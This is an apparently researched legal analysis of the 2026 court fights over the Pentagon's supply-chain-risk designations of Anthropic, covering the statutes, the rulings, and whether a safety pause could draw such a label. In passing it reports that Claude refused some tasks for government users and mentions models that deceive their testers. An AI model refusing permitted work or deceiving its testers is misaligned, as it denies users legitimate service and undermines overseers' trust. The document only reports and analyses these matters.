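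The lawyers also cited an internal memo of February 27 in which Amodei attacked the department and OpenAI, which had just announced its own Pentagon agreement. The memo became public in an article dated March 4, the day after the determination, and there is no sign that the department knew of it earlier. The memo may have deepened the hostility but cannot have caused the designation.

The two courts considered largely the same events but disagreed about why the department acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, while the appeals court majority in Washington found that they were responding to the company's refusal of a contract term.

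### Still bargaining

On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4, the day the notices arrived, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new language, and said he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time".

Government lawyers argued that a department bent on punishing speech would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. Lin disagreed, saying the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. Alternatively, the designation may have been a bargaining tool meant to make Anthropic sign. Michael's email fits that explanation too, but does not prove it.

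If the department was bargaining, its terms were unclear. On February 24 Hegseth had implied that Anthropic could avoid the label by accepting all lawful uses. In a later court filing, government lawyers wrote that the department feared secret changes to the model, whatever rights its contract gave it. Lin read this as an admission that signing on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the label. A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore give up its restrictions and still be penalized, which weakens the case for giving them up.

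The government's interest in Anthropic's technology soon became public. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together. According to news reports from around that time, which Anthropic filed with the court, the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

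NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, whose Section 4713 designation was still in force. Lin found the cooperation inconsistent with a real belief that Anthropic was a saboteur, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain it. Agencies may have trusted Anthropic to help find software flaws but not to supply models for combat. Still, the officials who sought access to Mythos evidently did not consider all of the company's products dangerous.

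The episode also shows how much the government's bargaining position depends on what a developer has to offer. Six weeks after Trump wrote that the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology, the company had a new model that agencies wanted. A developer that had stopped all its work for safety reasons would have had nothing comparable to offer the White House.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic had to file its March 9 challenges in two courts. Lawfare explains that a company excluded under Section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of being notified. Anthropic sued in the federal trial court in northern California over the Section 3252 designation and the posts by Trump and Hegseth.

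On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures challenged in her court and restored the situation as it stood on February 27. The department could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8, Katsas, Rao and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Anthropic said it had needed to sue but remained focused on "working productively with the government". From then on,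 the department could exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, although an injunction stopped it from doing so under the other statute.

The final rulings left the two courts split as before. On August 27, Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and made her injunction permanent. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she refused the government even a short administrative stay. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Mondaq notes that the California injunction survived because the two courts applied different statutes. The department's deadline for ending its work with Anthropic was September 30.

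Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, either by the same panel or by all the court's active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and had overlooked evidence of retaliation. Anthropic also said the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

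The full court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. He predicted a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government could also appeal Lin's final judgment, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, but it is unclear whether it has.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
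|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both | Anthropic files its two suits |
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Lin suspends the Section 3252 designation and the measures announced in the posts |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The panel refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Lin rules for Anthropic and makes the injunction permanent |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the Section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
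| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| November 18 | D.C. Circuit | The government opposes a rehearing |

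## What does a supply-chain-risk label do, and who can be given one?

A supply-chain-risk designation lets a federal agency exclude a supplier's technology from its own purchases and from the work contractors do for it. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713, but only the Section 4713 designation has survived in court, largely because the laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers what "an adversary" might do to a system, while Section 4713 covers what "any person" might do.

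### Two laws, eight years apart

Congress put what became Section 3252 into the defense authorization act for 2011. Lawmakers feared that the Defense Department had exposed its networks to attack by buying information technology from around the world. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites a 2010 Senate report about suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code" and a 2012 department instruction that describes the threat as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

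Section 4713 dates from 2018 and applies across the federal procurement system, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Petitions against designations under it go only to the D.C. Circuit, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
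|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product or service |
| Effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system's function, use or operation | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
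| Who decides | The Secretary of War | The head of an executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Steps required first | Consultation, a risk assessment, a joint recommendation, a written finding and notice to Congress | A joint recommendation, notice to the supplier, a written finding and notice to Congress |
| The supplier's chance to reply | None required by the statute beforehand | 30 days beforehand, unless the agency head finds the matter urgent |
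| What the agency may exclude | The supplier's technology in purchases for national security systems, including through subcontracts | The supplier's technology in the agency's purchases and in contractors' work for the agency |
| Reviewing court | A federal trial court, in an ordinary lawsuit | The D.C. Circuit, directly |

Section 3252 applies only to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and inside weapons. If a defense office buys a chatbot to summarize cafeteria surveys, the purchase is probably outside Section 3252. Section 4713 isn't limited to national security systems, so it could cover the same purchase.

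Neither law exempts American companies. As worded, Section 3252 can apply to an innocent supplier, because the adversary could be a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the supplier's software. In Anthropic's case, government lawyers instead told Lin that the company itself might turn to sabotage.

The courts had few earlier cases to guide them. The Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog calls the 2018 act "rarely used", and Lawfare's Roger Parloff describes the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic as unprecedented. Both courts therefore relied heavily on the wording of the statutes.

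### The required steps, and what the department did

A Section 3252 designation is supposed to start with consultation inside the department. The regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Other senior officials then base a joint recommendation to the secretary on that assessment.

In Anthropic's case, the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer made a joint recommendation and wrote that they had consulted the relevant officials. But the risk assessment came from Michael, in a memo. He later explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025. Lin found that this violated the regulations, since Michael did not claim that anyone had amended them or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. An intelligence official would have had less reason than Michael, the department's negotiator,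 to see a contract dispute as a security threat.

The secretary must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth signed a document containing those words, but Lin found no sign that he or anyone else had considered an alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude under the department's ordinary purchasing powers, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. Government lawyers said this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised that problem in his memo, and that the ordinary rules already seem to cover risky subcontractors.

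The department's notice to Congress must discuss the milder measures it considered and why they would not have worked. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none contained that discussion.

Section 3252 does not require the secretary to hear from a supplier before designating it a risk. Lin suggested that Congress left out this requirement because it expected most targets to be foreign actors without due process rights. Hegseth gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the department after the designation had taken effect.

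Section 4713 normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and consider its reply before deciding. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, he can act first and hear from the supplier later. Hegseth made that finding, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, an analysis for federal contractors. Anthropic received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed with the appeals court, and by then it had already sued.

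The department did reconsider, and Anthropic told the court on June 4 that it had received the decision, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The exclusion had been in force for three months by then and remained so. Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it, which seems inconsistent with treating Claude as an urgent danger. The department could reply that it needed the time to remove Claude from working systems without disrupting them.

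The two courts treated the missed steps differently. Under the test Lin applied, an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision, and she held that the department's errors under Section 3252 failed that test. The D.C. Circuit majority excused the missed steps under Section 4713 because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's account of the rehearing petition. This reasoning most readily excuses officials who skip a hearing because they have already made up their minds.

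The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was available. The National Law Review reports that the judges let him make a "clean break" with Anthropic to avoid the delay and expense of examining the department's uses of Claude system by system. Anthropic had argued that an ordinary contract termination would do less damage to its reputation. The majority answered that a termination would have been just as damaging if the department had given the same security reasons for it.

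### What the label does not do

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a developer as a supplier, but not force it to do any work. Hegseth announced in his post of February 27 that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, but a designation could not require Anthropic to do so.

In court, government lawyers said the Section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from procurements that involve national security systems. It did not apply to civilian agencies, which cut off Claude because of Trump's order. It also gave Hegseth no authority over contractors' unrelated business, and the government conceded that the contractor boycott he announced had no basis in the statute. The regulations also exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. The designation should not affect, for example, a shipbuilder's accountants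 who use Claude to check the company's electricity bills.

Section 4713 covers more of a contractor's work, but it doesn't cover unrelated business either. A standard contract clause forbids contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review's lawyers find this hard to apply to shared office systems. For example, a contractor might use hiring software that runs on Claude to recruit for both defense projects and other work. The lawyers expect some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely because they can't tell which uses are forbidden.

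Hegseth's designation under Section 4713 also covers only his own department. The Treasury, for instance, would have to make its own findings before it could use the statute against Anthropic.

### A delivered model does not change

Besides interference during an operation, Michael's memo warned of "drift", by which he meant that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

The evidence before Lin ruled out both. A delivered Claude model is static, so it cannot degrade by itself, and Anthropic has no access to it. Anthropic also cannot patch one part of a model, as a software company can with a program. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

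To test a new model, the cloud providers and the department give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its responses with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

In Washington, as in California, the government fell back on the fear that future models might contain hidden limits. Hegseth now called this his "true concern", according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

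The majority found this concern sufficient. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges concluded that Anthropic can influence what Claude does because it trains the model and could in theory push updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, although the law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Katsas, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

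Lin, by contrast, treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. The two accounts are compatible if Lin meant models already delivered and Katsas meant future models. Anthropic can't enforce the policy through a copy of Claude it has already delivered, but it can train the next version to refuse uses the policy prohibits. That refusal would surprise a commander only if the department tested the new version, missed the refusal and installed the model.

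According to the majority, Anthropic differed from other developers in that it seemed willing to train its models to refuse uses the department wanted.

### Three judges on what counts as a risk

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Lin rejected this because she read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly and kept to them. The government replied that a company hostile enough to criticize the department in public might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin saw no evidence for this, and thought sabotage would be surprising after months of cordial negotiations.

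The wording of Section 3252 strongly supports Lin. It describes an "adversary" who may "sabotage", act "maliciously" or "subvert" a system, which does not sound like a supplier that refuses a contract term. Thayer objects that her ruling discounts what the department must be able to demand from an AI provider it relies on for its missions. That may be a good reason for Congress to write a broader law, but it does not make such a provider an adversary under this one. The D.C. Circuit majority did not really disagree with Lin on this point. According to the National Law Review, the majority acknowledged that she had reasonably found no bad motive.

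Katsas held that Section 4713 requires no bad motive. As CCIA explains, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". By these definitions, Anthropic does both when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, because it controls how the model works and declines to allow some uses. For Katsas, the law therefore depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that he wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He also called the manipulation a "certainty", although the statute requires only a risk.

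Several features of the text favor Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it could have copied "adversary" from the 2011 law. It attached "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function, not to "manipulate". It also added "extract data", which a person can do for good or bad reasons.

In her dissent, Judge Henderson relied on the words around "manipulate". The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, which would limit "manipulate" to something hostile and deceptive. Henderson also concluded from the law's legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

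Her reading needs an explanation for why Congress wrote "any person". Congress may have wanted to cover hostile acts by a wider range of people, without covering acts that aren't hostile. A criminal gang or an angry employee might not be an "adversary" in the military sense, but either could sabotage a piece of software.

Katsas's reading has a harder problem with the word "maliciously". To the department, a trained refusal is an unwanted function, and Congress expressly covered unwanted functions that someone introduces maliciously. If "manipulate" means "control", the government never has to prove malice, because it can call any unwanted function a manipulation. "Sabotage" would also become redundant. Henderson's reading gives each of these words a distinct role, so it seems the better account of the text, even though Katsas has a fair point about "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic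 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The majority's definition could cover almost any technology company, since all of them control how their products work and most limit what customers may do. Henderson warned that a contractor facing a disputed term would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the label. The secretary would still have to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is available. But the majority gave the department "more deference" on questions of national security, so this requirement probably does little to protect a supplier that already meets the definition.

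### Could the government label a developer that pauses?

The closest published argument comes from lawyers writing in the National Law Review about business software, not AI safety. They point out that a company selling software over the internet can usually cut off a customer who doesn't pay. They argue that, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government could label such a company a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" access. Any conclusion about a safety pause is an inference from that argument and the three judges' readings.

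Of the ways a developer might pause a model, withdrawing a hosted one best fits Katsas's definition. Suppose an agency uses a model on the developer's servers, and the developer switches it off after a test shows that the model can be tricked into leaking classified files. The developer has controlled the product's operation and declined to allow its use. Its reason would not matter, even if the evidence was strong. This case fits the definition even better than Anthropic's did, because the developer stops the whole service, whereas Claude refused only some tasks.

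The developer could argue that an exclusion is pointless once the service is off. The government would probably reply that it may be using the developer's other models and cannot depend on a company that might withdraw those too. The government would have a good chance of winning, given the deference the majority showed Hegseth.

A developer might be labeled a supply-chain risk without ever pausing its model, because the lawyers' example depends on a supplier's ability to cut off access, not on its having done so. A developer that insists on a right to suspend its model for safety reasons would announce both the ability and the willingness that Katsas found in Anthropic. It would be safer if the department had agreed to that right in a signed contract, since officials would then struggle to explain why a term they had accepted was an intolerable risk.

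The government would have a weaker case for labeling a developer a supply-chain risk if the developer refuses to release a finished model. The label's definition concerns interference with a product's function, use or operation, and the government does not yet have this product. The model it already has is static and would run as before, although officials could argue that they depend on regular replacements and that withholding one disrupts their work.

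Under Katsas's reading, a developer that finds a new model dangerous has a strange incentive to keep it in-house rather than train it to refuse the dangerous tasks and then sell it. Selling the restricted model gives the government more to use, but it is also very close to what Anthropic did, so it carries more risk of a designation than withholding the model.

A halt in training is even further from the definition, because there is no product yet for anyone to manipulate. A new model that the department had ordered under contract might be an exception, but a missed deadline is normally a matter for contract law. Without such a contract, the government would have to argue that a developer without a next model is a risk because its current one will become outdated. That is a reason to look for another supplier, but even a court willing to define "manipulate" very broadly would find it hard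 to count it as manipulation.

Restricting internal use is the hardest kind of pause to fit into the statute. If a developer stops its own engineers from using a model to write code, the government's copies do not change. The government would have a plausible case only if the restriction interrupted a service it was using, for example because the developer relied on the model to keep its servers running.

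The government could not label a developer merely for one of these pauses under Lin's reading of Section 3252, or under Section 4713 if Henderson's reading prevailed. It would need evidence of hostility or deception, such as a message showing that executives timed a shutdown to wreck a military operation. Secretly making a hosted model worse at military tasks while claiming to provide full service could also qualify. A developer that announces its pause and explains why would therefore be in a much stronger position under these two readings, but its openness would make no difference under Katsas's reading.

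Publishing the reason is risky for the developer, however, because officials could use its own evidence of danger against it. Something similar has already happened to Anthropic. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank pointed to the company's statements about the threats that frontier AI models pose when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

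Whether such evidence supports a designation depends on where the danger comes from, because both statutes concern what a person or an adversary might do to a product. A model that deceives its testers without anyone having trained it to do so is dangerous, but it is not clear that anyone has manipulated it. If a developer paused because outsiders had poisoned its training data, however, it would be giving the department evidence of the threat Congress had in mind, and the government might be able to label the developer even under Lin's reading.

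### How the law could change

Only the D.C. Circuit hears these petitions, so the panel's reading of Section 4713 will apply nationwide unless the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. If the full court rehears the case, as Morse expects, it could adopt Henderson's interpretation.

Congress could also amend the definition in Section 4713. If it inserted "maliciously" before "manipulate", the government would have to prove the bad motive that Katsas found unnecessary. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill about large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, but describes it as a bill on incident reporting, which is separate from the power to exclude suppliers.

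## When is pressure on a contractor unconstitutional?

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government can choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer does. Lin cited the case in her August order. An agency can drop an AI developer because its price is too high, its model is too slow or its contract terms are unacceptable.

The First Amendment bars officials from using contracts to punish a company for its speech or to control what it says outside the work they pay for. The Fifth Amendment bars them from taking away certain legal rights without giving the company notice and a chance to respond.

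### What the Supreme Court has held

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas claimed that county commissioners had ended his contract because he criticized them in public. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors against such retaliation. It did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection, so protection is less certain for a developer that has never sold to the government.

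Contractors get less protection for their speech than ordinary citizens, however. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board fired a teacher for writing a letter to a newspaper that criticized the board's handling of school funding. The Court ruled for the teacher after weighing his interest in commenting on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. Since *Umbehr*, courts have applied this balancing test to contractors too. A county could probably drop a security firm whose owner told a reporter about gaps in the courthouse patrols, even though courthouse safety is a public matter.

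Officials also may not punish a speaker by coercing other companies to cut ties with it, though they may try to persuade them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go forward. In EFF's *amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), free-speech groups backing Anthropic cited a similar case, *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015). An Illinois sheriff had written to credit-card companies to get them to cut off payments to a website that ran adult advertisements, and a federal appeals court ordered him to stop.

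A fourth case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), concerns conditions attached to government money. Groups that took federal funds to fight HIV and AIDS abroad challenged a requirement to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck it down. The government can decide which program it pays for, but it can't use the payment to dictate what the recipient professes outside that program. A taxpayers' group made this argument for Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, objecting to "Unconstitutional Conditions Outside Relevant Contracting" (TPAF, 2026).

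Under that 2013 decision, the Department of War can ask for a model with no usage policy, because that is a term of the product it is buying. It could not make the developer stop arguing in public for limits on military AI. A demand that the developer drop its usage policy for every customer would fall between the two. It would reach beyond the funded work, but a usage policy is a business term as well as a statement of principle, and a court might not treat it as speech.

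### How Lin found retaliation

Under the test that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied, a company claiming retaliation must prove that it engaged in activity protected by the First Amendment, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response, though not necessarily the only one. Even then, the government can win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the protected activity, not just that it could have.

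Government lawyers said Anthropic's claim failed at the outset because its statements were part of a contract negotiation and "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue". Lin disagreed, reasoning that the proper limits on the government's use of powerful AI are a matter of public concern even when two parties discuss them in a negotiation. She counted both Anthropic's private statements to officials and Amodei's public statements as protected speech.

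The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology.

The main dispute was over the officials' motive. Lin began with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the department. The government argued that officials objected to the refusal itself. Lin thought "strong-arm" must refer to public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the department change suppliers. She also saw little reason for officials to announce the punishment on social media before starting the formal process, except to make an example of the company.

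Michael's memo gave Lin more direct evidence. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and gave this as a reason to distrust the company. Lin concluded that the press dispute was the principal reason the risk had supposedly grown. Her conclusion is debatable because Michael also listed Anthropic's contract terms and its supposed demand for an approval role. But the test requires only a substantial motive, and it is hard to read the memo without finding one.

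The timing is weaker evidence. No official had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the posts came a day after Amodei published his refusal. But that day, February 27, was also Hegseth's deadline, so officials who cared only about the contract term would have acted at about the same time.

The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures against a company that had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not, for two main reasons. First, the department's professed fear of secret changes to the model suggested that the disputed term was not decisive. Second, the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without expressing distrust. The government's lawyers pointed to one email in which Michael mentioned "trust", but he was asking Anthropic to trust the department.

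The evidence from those two years is less one-sided than Lin suggests. The department had accepted a supplier's old terms, but this does not show that it would have tolerated a refusal of the new terms it had been demanding since the fall.

### Punishment or purchasing?

The government also asked Lin to use the Pickering balance, which would give its interests more weight. She held that the balance applies when the government acts as a buyer, for example by ending a contract or declining to award one. Here it had used sovereign power, meaning the power it holds over everyone, not only its contractors.

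The judge relied partly on how far the measures went. Trump had permanently shut Anthropic out of every federal agency, and Hegseth had announced the contractor boycott. A buyer has no need to control whom its other suppliers trade with. She also relied on the public denunciations, because making an example of one company can deter others. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Pickering does not cover actions other than keeping or ending a contract.

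Lin added that Anthropic would win even under Pickering. She accepted that national security is an important interest, but nobody had shown that barring Claude from agencies with no security role would protect national security. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, the continued bargaining and the later interest in Mythos made the stated security fear harder to believe.

In an earlier case, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the appeals court above Lin's rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order. The order had a legitimate national security basis and contained no retaliatory language, and the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued alongside it. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves. The two rulings suggest that an administration could apply much of the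 same pressure, but give a court far less evidence of retaliation, by keeping hostile language out of its orders.

### The right to answer first

A company has no general right to a hearing before the government stops buying from it. But Lin found a Fifth Amendment violation under a doctrine called "stigma-plus", which requires both damage to reputation and the loss of a legal right. In the leading case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a state law let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers, and it barred others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic's reputation suffered when Hegseth labeled it a security risk, and it lost the right to compete for federal work on equal terms with other companies.

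How much procedure a company is owed depends on what it stands to lose, how likely the officials are to be wrong, and how much a hearing would burden them. Lin thought the risk of error was serious because Michael had misunderstood the technology, and Anthropic could easily have corrected him if asked. She saw no urgency that would excuse the failure to ask, since the department decides when to install future models.

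She relied heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided on August 18, nine days before her ruling. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some contracts. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should first have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

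The D.C. Circuit majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech and that exclusion is a serious penalty. Katsas rejected the speech claim because he found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a $200 million award. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic finally refused the all-lawful-uses term. Katsas read Hegseth's post as a complaint about that refusal, since it accused Anthropic of showing "how not to do business" with the Pentagon. He dismissed the post's insults as rhetoric that "seldom provides a sound basis"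 for judging whether the government acted lawfully.

The department had tolerated both Anthropic's restrictions and its advocacy for about two years, so neither explains by itself why the department acted in February. By then, Anthropic had refused a new term for the last time and the dispute had become a public fight. Katsas explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but he explains less convincingly why officials wrote about the press in their justification. The passages in Reason's extract do not discuss Michael's memo.

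The majority rejected the due process claim mainly because of urgency. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. They also noted that Anthropic was able to respond afterward but didn't change Hegseth's mind. Anthropic had objected that the department kept using Claude in the meantime, but the majority thought this use was limited.

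Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term. A war is a good reason to want a dependable supplier quickly, but it does less to explain why he could not have used those days to show Anthropic the evidence and read a reply. The majority concluded that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference for Anthropic, although the same court had refused to presume this in *Hesai* about five weeks before.

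Henderson did not reach the constitutional claims because she thought the statute had never authorized the exclusion.

### "No quarrel" with California

The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. This position is coherent as far as the statutes go, because only Section 3252 requires an adversary.

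The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on speech. They may differ partly because the courts judged different actions. Lin considered the designation together with the government-wide cut-off and the contractor boycott, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower Section 4713 exclusion. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had told the judges that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" with different scopes and procedures, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

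The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when officials have mixed motives. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, while Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive.

These differences reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's speech helped cause one and had no connection to the other.

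The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic repeated its retaliation claim in its rehearing petition and added that the due process ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents. According to the petition, outside parties had already filed fifteen briefs in the case. The government answered that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That position is easier to defend for the speech claim, which depends on the facts of one negotiation, than for the due process claim, which concerns when an agency may label an American company before hearing from it.

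### What a win secures

A contractor that wins a constitutional case regains the position it held before the violation, but it is not guaranteed the government's business. In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on March 26, 2026, Judge Lin told the agencies to stop carrying out the directives and to report on their compliance by April 6. She added that the order "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products or services".

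In August, Lin granted Anthropic the permanent relief it had asked for and left the precise terms to a separate order. She declared the measures unlawful and vacated (cancelled) the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive. In *Hesai*, the appeals court had left the label in place while the Pentagon repeated the procedure properly. Lin refused to do the same because the department's errors went beyond procedure. A company that wins only on due process could face the same outcome as in *Hesai* and spend months under a label that a court has already found defective.

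She also issued a permanent injunction, because vacating the department's actions would not have stopped other agencies from following Trump's directive. The injunction binds the agencies but not Trump, who was not a defendant. The agencies may still end contracts lawfully.

Anthropic argued that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using a company's products, but Judge Lin found that it had not shown this. She blocked the directive because it was retaliatory and because Anthropic had no chance to respond. A future president might therefore be able to order the same cut-off for a reason unrelated to speech, with proper notice.

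Neither court awarded Anthropic money. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not provide for damages. A customer that left in the 27 days before the injunction may not come back, and a court can't order it to return.

### Is a safety pause speech?

A developer's published report explaining why it has stopped training a model is speech, and both courts would protect it, but the decision to stop is probably not speech. The closest precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools had kept military recruiters away from their students to protest the ban on openly gay service members. The Supreme Court held that excluding recruiters was conduct, not speech, because an observer would not know it was a protest unless the schools said so. Similarly, someone who sees an idle data center cannot tell whether the developer found a danger,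 ran out of money or lost its electricity supply.

A developer could argue that its decisions about a model are editorial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer's choices about what its model will say look somewhat similar. The argument is more promising for a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests than for one that trains no model. It is also weak when a model writes code or steers a drone, because the danger then comes from what the system does.

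A developer that pauses silently therefore has almost no First Amendment claim under either ruling. It would have to rely on the statutes and on the Fifth Amendment, which protects companies whether or not they have spoken. Under Lin's reasoning, the department would have to show the developer its evidence and consider a reply before labeling it a security risk, unless there were real urgency. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a court could fairly easily find urgency if the developer had just switched off a service that troops were using. If the department declined to renew the contract and said nothing damaging, the developer would probably not be entitled to a hearing.

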